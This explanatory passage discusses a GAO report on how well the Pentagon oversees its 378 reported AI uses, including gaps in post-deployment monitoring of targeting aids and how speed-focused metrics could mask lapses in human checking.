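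GAO writes that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. That is 126 for each of the three people in the division. They aren't supposed to inspect every project, since the services do most of the work, but they could hardly run regular audits across the whole department.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the AI in operations. Identifying risks isn't necessarily a bad sign, because testing is meant to find them, and a team that reported none might not have looked.

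Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 378. But monitoring is the only way to learn that an aid has begun to miss more targets, and a project without a monitoring plan may not have the budget for staff to open unflagged cases. GAO's findings cover policies, posts and meetings, so they don't show how often operators check an aid's output or whether they catch its errors.

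The Pentagon's priorities have also moved towards speed. Its January 2026 strategy set new deadlines for AI development and called for measures of how new AI tools affect military missions. Those measures could include the share of targets an aid misses and the share of wrong recommendations that people catch. If they cover only targets processed or minutes saved, a unit that stopped checking would appear to have improved.
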